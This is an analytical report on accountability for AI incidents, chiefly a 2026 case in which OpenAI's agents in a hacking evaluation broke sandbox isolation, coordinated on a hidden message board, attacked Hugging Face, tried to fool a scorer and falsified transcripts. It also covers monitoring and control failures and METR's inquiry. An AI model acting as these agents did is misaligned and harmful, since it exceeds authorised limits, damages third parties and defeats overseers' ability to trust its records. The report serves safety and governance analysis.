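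The cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn thinks Amazon sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect the product. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) writes that he cannot recall AWS ever publicly demanding that the Financial Times correct its coverage of a routine outage. This is decent evidence that Amazon wanted to protect the product, but it could have wanted that and still been right about the cause. Amazon also did not name the engineer, and it was replying to a story that blamed its AI.

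AWS gives its customers more careful advice. *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* warns them against finding only human errors without providing training or automation to prevent them. Elsewhere AWS tells customers that "Correction of Error", its procedure for reviewing incidents, is not a way of finding someone to blame. Amazon partly followed this advice after the outage. It introduced mandatory peer review for production access and, according to Jacobs, gave staff more training in using its AI tools. These measures fit an explanation based on poor access controls better than one based on a careless user.

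### The March outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, had more serious trouble in March 2026. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported that wrong delivery times at checkout on 2 March led to about 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million errors, and that Q was one of the triggers. On 5 March another change led to 6.3 million lost orders. Someone had deployed it without following a formal documentation and approval process.

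Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and CNBC also viewed the documents, according to Fortune (2026). Whoever deleted the reference might have been hiding an embarrassing cause or removing a claim that had turned out to be wrong.

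In a second correction, on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when the advice came from the tool. It also conceded that its own systems had let a user error have a "broader impact than it should have", which makes whoever designed and ran those systems partly responsible.

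The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Business Insider instead described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 important retail systems. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, document it in an approval tool and pass automated checks. Amazon's denial and the Business Insider report could both be accurate if the reset applied to every change, with or without AI. Amazon has not confirmed this, and the report of a senior sign-off rule remains disputed.

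### Control, or a name to blame

Sign-off gives real control if the reviewer can recognise a bad change before it takes effect and is free to refuse it. A command to delete a live environment is short and alarming, so a second engineer who saw it beforehand would probably have questioned it. Peer review might well have prevented the December outage, provided the reviewer saw the agent's commands. Amazon's phrase "peer review for production access" leaves unclear whether the reviewer would see them. A colleague could approve the engineer's access in the morning without anyone reviewing the deletion the agent generates that afternoon.

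A reviewer would have had more trouble catching the errors behind the March outages. Someone who consults the same outdated wiki may accept the same bad advice, just as the retailer's reviewing agent passed the duplicate refunds. The change on 5 March bypassed formal approval. Requiring an extra signature does little when engineers can skip the approval process, unless software blocks any change without that signature.

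Reviewers also need time, as the employee with 400 refunds did. If six engineers each produce ten AI-assisted changes a day, a senior colleague who spends ten minutes on each change would need ten hours to review them all. Quinn argues that peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. By Roytburg's figures, the company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and January 2026, though the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers and it is unclear how many capable reviewers left. There may also be far more code to review. Goldberg (2026) says in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of code in a new Amazon product.

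There is still a case for making review compulsory. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a code-checking tool and so benefits from such findings, but the gap suggests that developers who distrust the code do not reliably check it.

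A company can tell which kind of sign-off it has by recording how long reviewers spend on each change, how often they reject one and what happens to them when they do. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds and managers respond to a growing queue by asking them to hurry, the signature mostly serves to identify someone to blame when a change causes an incident. Senior engineers would then take blame that might otherwise have fallen on their junior colleagues, so they have good reason to insist on enough time to review and the right to reject changes before they agree to sign.

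## The Hugging Face breach and the human decisions behind it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well they could hack. About 1,200 of them had started exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI never meant to exist, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI told them to, but its staff had seen warning signs in late May, late June and early July, and each time the work either carried on or soon restarted.

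Amazon could at least point to one engineer and one role with too much access. With 1,200 agents and several teams of staff, it is much harder to say whose mistake it was.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account of the incident. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers what the agents did and why. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, worked with the research group Redwood Research within limits it had agreed with OpenAI.

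### How a hacking test became an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off some of the safeguards that are in the versions its customers use. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. But the sandboxes all got their software from one internal store, and the agents found ways to use it to get around the isolation.

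The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended flaw offers no way to get the flag in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI had trained the main model in the test to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the shared store, where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved.

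The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted these and passed. However, a published paper on ExploitGym describes a further check on how an agent got its flag, and the agents wrongly assumed that OpenAI was using it. Hundreds of them therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about the scoring.

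Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

### Whether one agent led the attack

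One agent looks like a ringleader. It joined the board on 9 July, took over the research of the agent that had started it, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that it gave about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agent runs METR picked at random, nine had received work from this agent, directly or through others.

These figures are less incriminating than they sound. Other agents gave the remaining 90 per cent of assignments. The sample of 30 agents is small, so the true share that received work from this agent could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. METR counted assignments of every kind, and most of this agent's were about making cheating look legitimate to the scorer. Its share of assignments had fallen to around 5 per cent by 11 July, when the attack took off, and METR concludes that it "was not a primary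 coordinator of the attack". All these numbers are rough, because METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts and caught them making errors.

Many agents shared the work of the attack. The agent that started the board suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. A different agent found some, and the next day it found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data. Others repeated the method, gained control of a server and began directing the rest. METR identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators. Most agents don't seem to have needed orders. METR found that, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an assignment or a division of labour was among the reasons for only 25, while 97 were interested in the scorer.

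Removing any one agent would probably have changed little. Another message board was running about five hours before the main one started, and agents had built others in May and June. The likelihood that another agent would have done the same matters to a company trying to prevent a repeat, though it may not excuse a person in the same position.

It is also odd to treat the coordinating agent as an individual. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had built for internal use, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. Copies of the same model differ only in their tasks, their budgets and what they have read. OpenAI can't discipline one copy as it might an employee. It can retrain the model or change the test, but the people responsible for the model and the test have to do that.

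### What OpenAI's staff decided

The table lists the main points at which people at OpenAI stopped the agents or could have. Its last column records the wording in OpenAI's technical report, because a passive verb lets a writer describe a decision without saying who made it.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who OpenAI names | What they knew | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Staff noticed agents breaking the rules during training | "An internal team" | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Active: the team "observed" this. Nothing on what it did next |
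| 27 June | Staff advised that a test could continue | "On-call response staff" | An ExploitGym run was using the software store as a message board and a route to other systems | Active, then passive: staff "advised" that stopping "was not required" |
| 5 July | An alert led staff to take the store offline | "Incident responders" and "OpenAI" | Someone or something had gained administrator control of the store | Active for the responders. The message board was "not apparent to leaders" |
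| 7 July | Tests restarted | Nobody | Staff had repaired the known weaknesses | Neither: the tests "resumed" |
| 19–20 July | Staff stopped ExploitGym and blocked new runs | "Incident responders" and "OpenAI" | At first, unusual activity tied to ExploitGym; by the 20th, a likely link to Hugging Face | Mostly active |
| 23–29 July | Staff shut down the research model's runs (23rd), its training (25th) and a leftover version (29th) | "OpenAI" for the 25th, nobody for the other dates | OpenAI's models had taken part in the attack | Active for the 25th, passive for the others |

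OpenAI names no individual in any of these entries. Responsibility for the restart is the hardest to assign, because the entry reads "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7" and mentions no people at all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post summarising the report, uses "we restarted", and METR writes that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments". Neither OpenAI document identifies who gave that approval or explains what that person had to check first.

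There are decent reasons to leave out names. An on-call employee could be publicly blamed for a failure that began weeks earlier and involved several teams. But OpenAI could have given job titles, so that a board or regulator would know whom to question, without encouraging the public to harass anyone.

The technical report also ends with a timeline of "key technical events", with dozens of entries, nearly all about what the agents did. It omits the late-May observation, the 27 June advice and the 7 July restart. A reader who skips to the timeline would see the agents act many times while OpenAI's staff do very little until 5 July. This is partly excusable because the timeline is labelled "technical" and the decisions appear earlier in the report. But the 27 June advice is the clearest case of somebody looking at the problem and letting it continue, and the timeline in the blog post also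 omits it.

### How much each decision mattered

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar list of decisions, but its entry for 27 June mentions roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages. These are METR's figures for the board of 8 to 13 July. OpenAI wiped the June board when it rebuilt the software store on 6 July, and neither OpenAI nor METR says how many agents used the June board.

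The mix-up is unfair to the on-call staff because it suggests they knew 1,200 agents were working together and let them continue. According to OpenAI, the staff had an alert that one part of the network was scanning another, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before, but OpenAI says its responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

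The staff did know that the agents were leaving each other messages, which was serious because the sandboxes existed to keep them apart. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff thought the run could continue, whom they advised or whether they had the power to stop it themselves. Without those facts, it is hard to say how much blame the staff deserve.

Stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs launched after the restart. But it might have led someone to ask harder questions before the next launch.

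The 7 July restart had a more direct effect. OpenAI's best defence is that it had fixed the store first. It had removed a login that many agents shared, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported a flaw to the store's developer. These repairs addressed how the agents had got out, but not why they had tried. OpenAI then resumed running ExploitGym, with its impossible tasks and persistent agents. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 an agent had reached the public internet.

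According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though responders had traced a message board to ExploitGym eight days earlier. It is unclear whether their ignorance was negligent. The on-call staff may never have passed on what they found, or nobody may have read their report. In either case, whoever designed the reporting process should explain the failure.

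The late-May observation may have mattered most, though it gets the least attention. OpenAI was then training several research models, including the one that later drove the attack. Training reinforces whatever earns a good score, and OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating. It also found that the more serious kinds of forbidden communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind this model. The agents that set up the July board had trained during the weeks when a board and a way onto the internet were available. If the team that noticed the problem in May had succeeded in getting training paused, the model might have had less practice at this behaviour. That is uncertain, and OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

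Once staff decided to stop the test, they acted fairly quickly. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. They did not find and shut down the last version of the model until 29 July, which suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where it was running.

The biggest interruption to the attack had come a week earlier, and nobody has publicly explained it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time, and all eleven main coordinators had stopped by then. METR suspects that something outside the agents stopped the runs but doesn't know what. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI stopped them to protect Hugging Face, and the company had not yet connected its agents to the attack.

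### The argument over the word "rogue"

In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reported for TIME that a model had "escaped containment". OpenAI's technical report uses the word "misaligned", meaning roughly that a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Others spoke of agents "going rogue".

Critics think this language shifts blame away from OpenAI's managers. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that talk of agents going rogue presents their autonomy as the cause of the breach and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. Dubach had made a similar point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, before the August reports came out, writing that people chose the goal, tools, computing power and permissions.

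Nguyen and her co-authors go further, describing what a model does as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. They would treat the breach as a conventional failure of safeguards, and they find it telling that OpenAI later dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

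Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from OpenAI. After the breach, it measured how often a model would attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. OpenAI had chosen to test without them. It had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, so it did little such monitoring of research tests like this one. OpenAI has a commercial reason to publicise the lower attack rate, since it reassures customers, and it calls some of these experiments preliminary. But if the result is even roughly right, the same model can be fairly safe or quite dangerous depending on how people set it up.

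The reply to the critics is that the agents knew they were going beyond their task. Their instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that their actions were outside the intended task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, but many others had doubts and carried on.

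This makes it hard to treat the model as a passive part of a badly built test. Clearer instructions might have been enough if the agents had misread vague ones, but these agents could state the limit correctly and still crossed it. A company that repaired only its network would still have a model that breaks rules it can state correctly, and the model might find another way out, as it did within hours of the July restart.

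So Nguyen and colleagues are right that the agents' behaviour came from human decisions, but investigators can't identify some of the most important decisions without studying that behaviour. Decisions about training are the obvious example. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a briefing from the AI policy think tank IAPS, mentions media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents. If those reports are accurate, the model's harmful tendencies were a risk that managers knew about and accepted.

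Their claim that there is no evidence the agents "could not be controlled" is also only partly convincing. People did stop the agents once they tried to. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents noted that their credentials no longer worked and waited. But the agents had already got past controls that OpenAI built to contain them, partly by finding previously unknown flaws. Controlling them required better safeguards than OpenAI had, which is a fair criticism of OpenAI and also a reason to worry about the model.

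"Rogue" therefore reasonably describes what the agents did, but it doesn't identify who should account for it. When a rogue trader loses a bank a fortune, people still ask who supervised him, even though the bank can sack him and a court can jail him. Nobody can sack or jail an agent, so the supervisors are the only people left to question.

Matthias would reply that they could not have predicted what a learning machine would do. That is true of the attack on Hugging Face in particular. But by 7 July OpenAI's staff had seen agents build a message board, get onto the internet against the rules and take over the software store. By Thompson's standard, that was warning enough. (Whether OpenAI is legally liable is a separate question.)

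Blaming "management" can be almost as vague as blaming the agents. It could mean the person who approved the restart, the researchers who gave agents budgets large enough to run for days, or the executives who decided how much to spend on monitoring. Singh explains more precisely how the warnings got lost. A researcher reading a transcript saw a model behaving oddly, a security tool flagged suspicious use of credentials, and an engineer saw that a service had stopped working. These were different kinds of problems to fix, and nobody had the job of deciding what they meant together.

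Singh compares this to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account, repeated judgements that a technical problem was manageable made it seem acceptable. The comparison fits the 7 July restart better than the 27 June advice. Repairing the store can make things seem back to normal, even if nobody has worked out why the agents attacked it.

### Who can stop a run now

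OpenAI has made or promised several changes to how it responds to such warnings. Software now monitors the written reasoning of models in many more of its tests and training runs, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they "have the option to end the relevant experiments". If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

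That is an improvement, because staff now need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas in June one carried on because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt whole categories of tests at once and to end a test automatically if nobody responds when paged.

OpenAI says who can stop a run in an emergency, though by function rather than job title. The paged responders seem to have something close to the authority to do so. Suppose the security team suspects an attack, but the research team, which has waited weeks for its results, is sure the alarm is false. OpenAI expects "those teams" to pause if they can't rule out a problem, but it does not say whether one team can overrule another.

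Other decisions remain open. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure will define severity levels and specify which teams must take part. It will also "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems, telling affected outsiders and approving a return to normal. OpenAI lists the procedure under "Changes made" but describes it in the future tense. As of 26 August, seven weeks after the restart that led to the breach, OpenAI had not said publicly who would approve the next restart.

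Singh proposes that a safety team assess the findings of both research and security staff before any restart. The team could demand further changes or refuse approval, and the company would have to record its evidence and reasons. Such a review would have shown the same people both the message board from June and the takeover of the store from July. It would slow research down, and a safety team under pressure to sign quickly could approve a restart without checking the findings properly, like a reviewer with too many code changes to read. The written reasons would at least help show whether the team had been free to refuse.

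OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it is difficult to check because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done. More alerts alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated both times.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on managing dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* points out that the framework used to belong to a preparedness team that OpenAI dissolved in July. An internal Safety Advisory Group now oversees the framework, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety more broadly.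 The advisory group makes recommendations to "OpenAI leadership", which could mean any of several people.

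## The inquiries into the breach and the dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI decided who could examine the Hugging Face breach from inside the company, which dates they could look at and how much they could publish. On 1 October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the breach. By then senators from both parties had sent questions to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

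### Six days at OpenAI

METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and sent in three investigators, including Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, bringing the total to roughly 1,300. Until then, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in some joint project. It was an agent's name, and usually meant the busy coordinator that looks like a ringleader. The investigators might have missed this if they had left after two days.

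OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the breach and how the agents had come to behave this way. METR could therefore describe what the agents did after tests restarted on 7 July, but its remit did not include judging whether the tests should have been restarted.

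Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was sensible, since the impossible tasks turned out to matter a great deal, but it also drew attention to the test when the model's training was off limits.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR was free to describe the terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cuts marked in the text. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, so readers can't tell how much blunter the first draft was.

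METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it needed because three people could not read that many transcripts in six days.

### Evidence the agents could alter

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but their judgement was often poor. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The agent that summarised the transcript failed to make clear that this was malicious. When METR asked another agent to check, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

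Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed. METR checked the work by hand where it could and says it knows less about this breach than about simpler ones.

The transcripts had problems too, because the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of those METR examined. The changes METR found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But better falsifications are harder to find, so the true figure could be higher.

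This weakens an assumption behind most investigations, that the party under investigation cannot edit the log. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts of the agents that sent them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board. This check shows that few agents were missing, but it does not show that each transcript was accurate.

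A second set of records helps more, particularly if somebody else keeps it. Hugging Face made its own forensic analysis and counted about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigator can look for actions that appear in only one company's records. If the retailer in the refund example blamed its employee because of an approval log, she could reasonably ask whether any of the agents had been able to write to it. METR argued in a post of 6 October, summarised in its *Updates*, that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security.

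### Whether METR should have accepted the terms

METR says that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It admits that this concern affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

OpenAI could have kept the investigators out, but it let them in and supplied more data when they found gaps. Without the investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents did.

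The critics object that OpenAI should not have had the choice. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the breach did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in specialists such as METR. METR's defence of its terms supports their case, because an investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, and a federal body would not need an invitation.

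METR had asked for much more than it got. On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms, it published proposals for investigating the root causes of such incidents. It wanted AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
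| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining with some data removed, to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

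OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the research model either, because the company had shut it down and encrypted it. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would attack again under different instructions. The training data probably matters most for accountability of everything in the table, because an investigator who finds that training rewarded this behaviour can ask who designed the rewards and who checked them.

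### How air-accident investigators separate blame from prevention

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets the international standard for air-accident investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB works on the same principle, as it did after Elaine Herzberg's death. Courts and prosecutors deal with compensation and punishment separately. This separation gives the people involved more reason to be candid with safety investigators, although they may still face charges.

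The NTSB can investigate without a company's permission. It can issue subpoenas, and it controls its own report. Manufacturers and airlines usually contribute technical knowledge, but they don't set the dates or decide which questions are out of scope.

Like an air-accident investigation, METR's inquiry looked for causes rather than culprits, but it lacked such an investigation's powers. Separating prevention from punishment is defensible only if someone is doing each job, and in July and August no other body was publicly examining whether anyone at OpenAI was at fault.

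Prevention also depends on what safety specialists call a just culture. An organisation with a just culture does not punish employees for honest mistakes or for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but it does not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. European Union aviation law has defined the term in roughly this way since 2014. The idea is that people will report their own errors and near misses if they know it is safe to do so, which lets the organisation fix problems before they cause an accident.

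In a just culture, reviewers commonly ask whether a colleague with the same training and information would probably have made the same decision. OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised on 27 June that a test could continue, are a good case for this question. If a colleague would probably have given the same advice, firing the person on duty would leave the next person just as likely to repeat the mistake. This reasoning differs from the excuse that Thompson rejects, that somebody else would have done it anyway. Someone who makes that excuse denies being a cause of the harm, while a reviewer in a just culture accepts that the employee was a cause and asks whether he or she did worse than a competent colleague would have.

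Somebody still has to draw the line between honest mistakes and misconduct. If an employer draws it privately and gives no reasons, its staff can't tell where it is or whether it is fair.

### Why OpenAI fired the three researchers

OpenAI's case against Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang concerns confidential information, and nobody accused them of causing the breach. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

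On 1 September the technology site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the story's source. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had taken part in METR's inquiry, and thought the three might have given him information. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with him on Signal, a messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same hour. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source.

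All three researchers had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning readable, because people can use it to catch misbehaviour. They say the company gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled.

Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says he had permission to discuss a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

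Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

OpenAI denies that the firings were a pretext. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said all three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal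 chats*, OpenAI also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details in public.

The timing, the lack of written reasons and the fact that all three had campaigned on the same issue fit the claim of pretext. But people who often talk to outside safety groups would also be obvious suspects in a leak to one of them, and OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, or at least grounds to suspect one. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", but OpenAI had not approved Signal for this work, and employees who delete their conversations with an outside auditor make it harder to show that they kept the company's secrets. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

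OpenAI's silence doesn't prove much, since employers often keep personnel matters private. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that the company had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed. That could be a sign of retaliation or of consistent strictness about secrecy.

OpenAI's managers may also have sincerely believed there was a leak and been wrong. Balesni has said that part of him would prefer to think the cause was a botched investigation and some paranoia after a long summer. The public record doesn't show what information, if any, was shared, or who decided on the firings. The claim of pretext would look much stronger if other employees whom OpenAI questioned about the leak had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs.

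### What the firings may do to reporting

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Korbak says some are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He and the others have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, it would be surprising if the firings had no effect. In June, staff saw agents leaving each other messages. An employee who sees that now knows that OpenAI fired the person who dealt with METR, and that he says he still doesn't know which message was the problem.

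This could happen even if OpenAI was right about all three. Employees can follow a strict rule if they know what it is. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, and Anthropic has gone some way towards this. In October it announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including the design of its models. These instructions are clearer, but they exclude the subject that most worried the fired researchers, new designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read.

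The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR, but so far it has not. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week pilot in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI redacted some of the findings. The pilot may have begun before the firings, so it is only modest evidence of OpenAI's intentions since then.

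Legal protection for employees who report a problem depends largely on whom they tell. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California law is probably the most relevant. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who reasonably believe the law has been violated and report it to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

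California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, adds protection for employees whose job is managing the most serious risks from AI. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has not broken the law. But the danger must arise from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

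Outside auditors such as METR and Redwood may be best able to understand a technical warning, but they are private organisations, and neither law protects a disclosure simply because an employee made it to them. Warnings inside the company are more likely to qualify, and Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He would have to show that he was warning of unlawful conduct or a sufficiently grave danger, and that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway.

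### The Senate, the FTC and the states

On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a six-page letter to Altman. He asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Two Democrats also wrote to Altman. Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that agents had used public websites to coordinate. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get the information they need to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied by pointing to its own investigation and published report.

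Hawley alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests go on. He relied heavily on METR's inquiry, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the inquiry did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the problem. OpenAI's technical report is better evidence for him because it reveals the advice of 27 June, although that advice shows only what the on-call staff knew and doesn't establish what Altman knew.

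Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's documents were due. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified and could explain what the agents had done, but the terms of METR's inquiry had excluded OpenAI's decisions, so he was poorly placed to say who approved the restart. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

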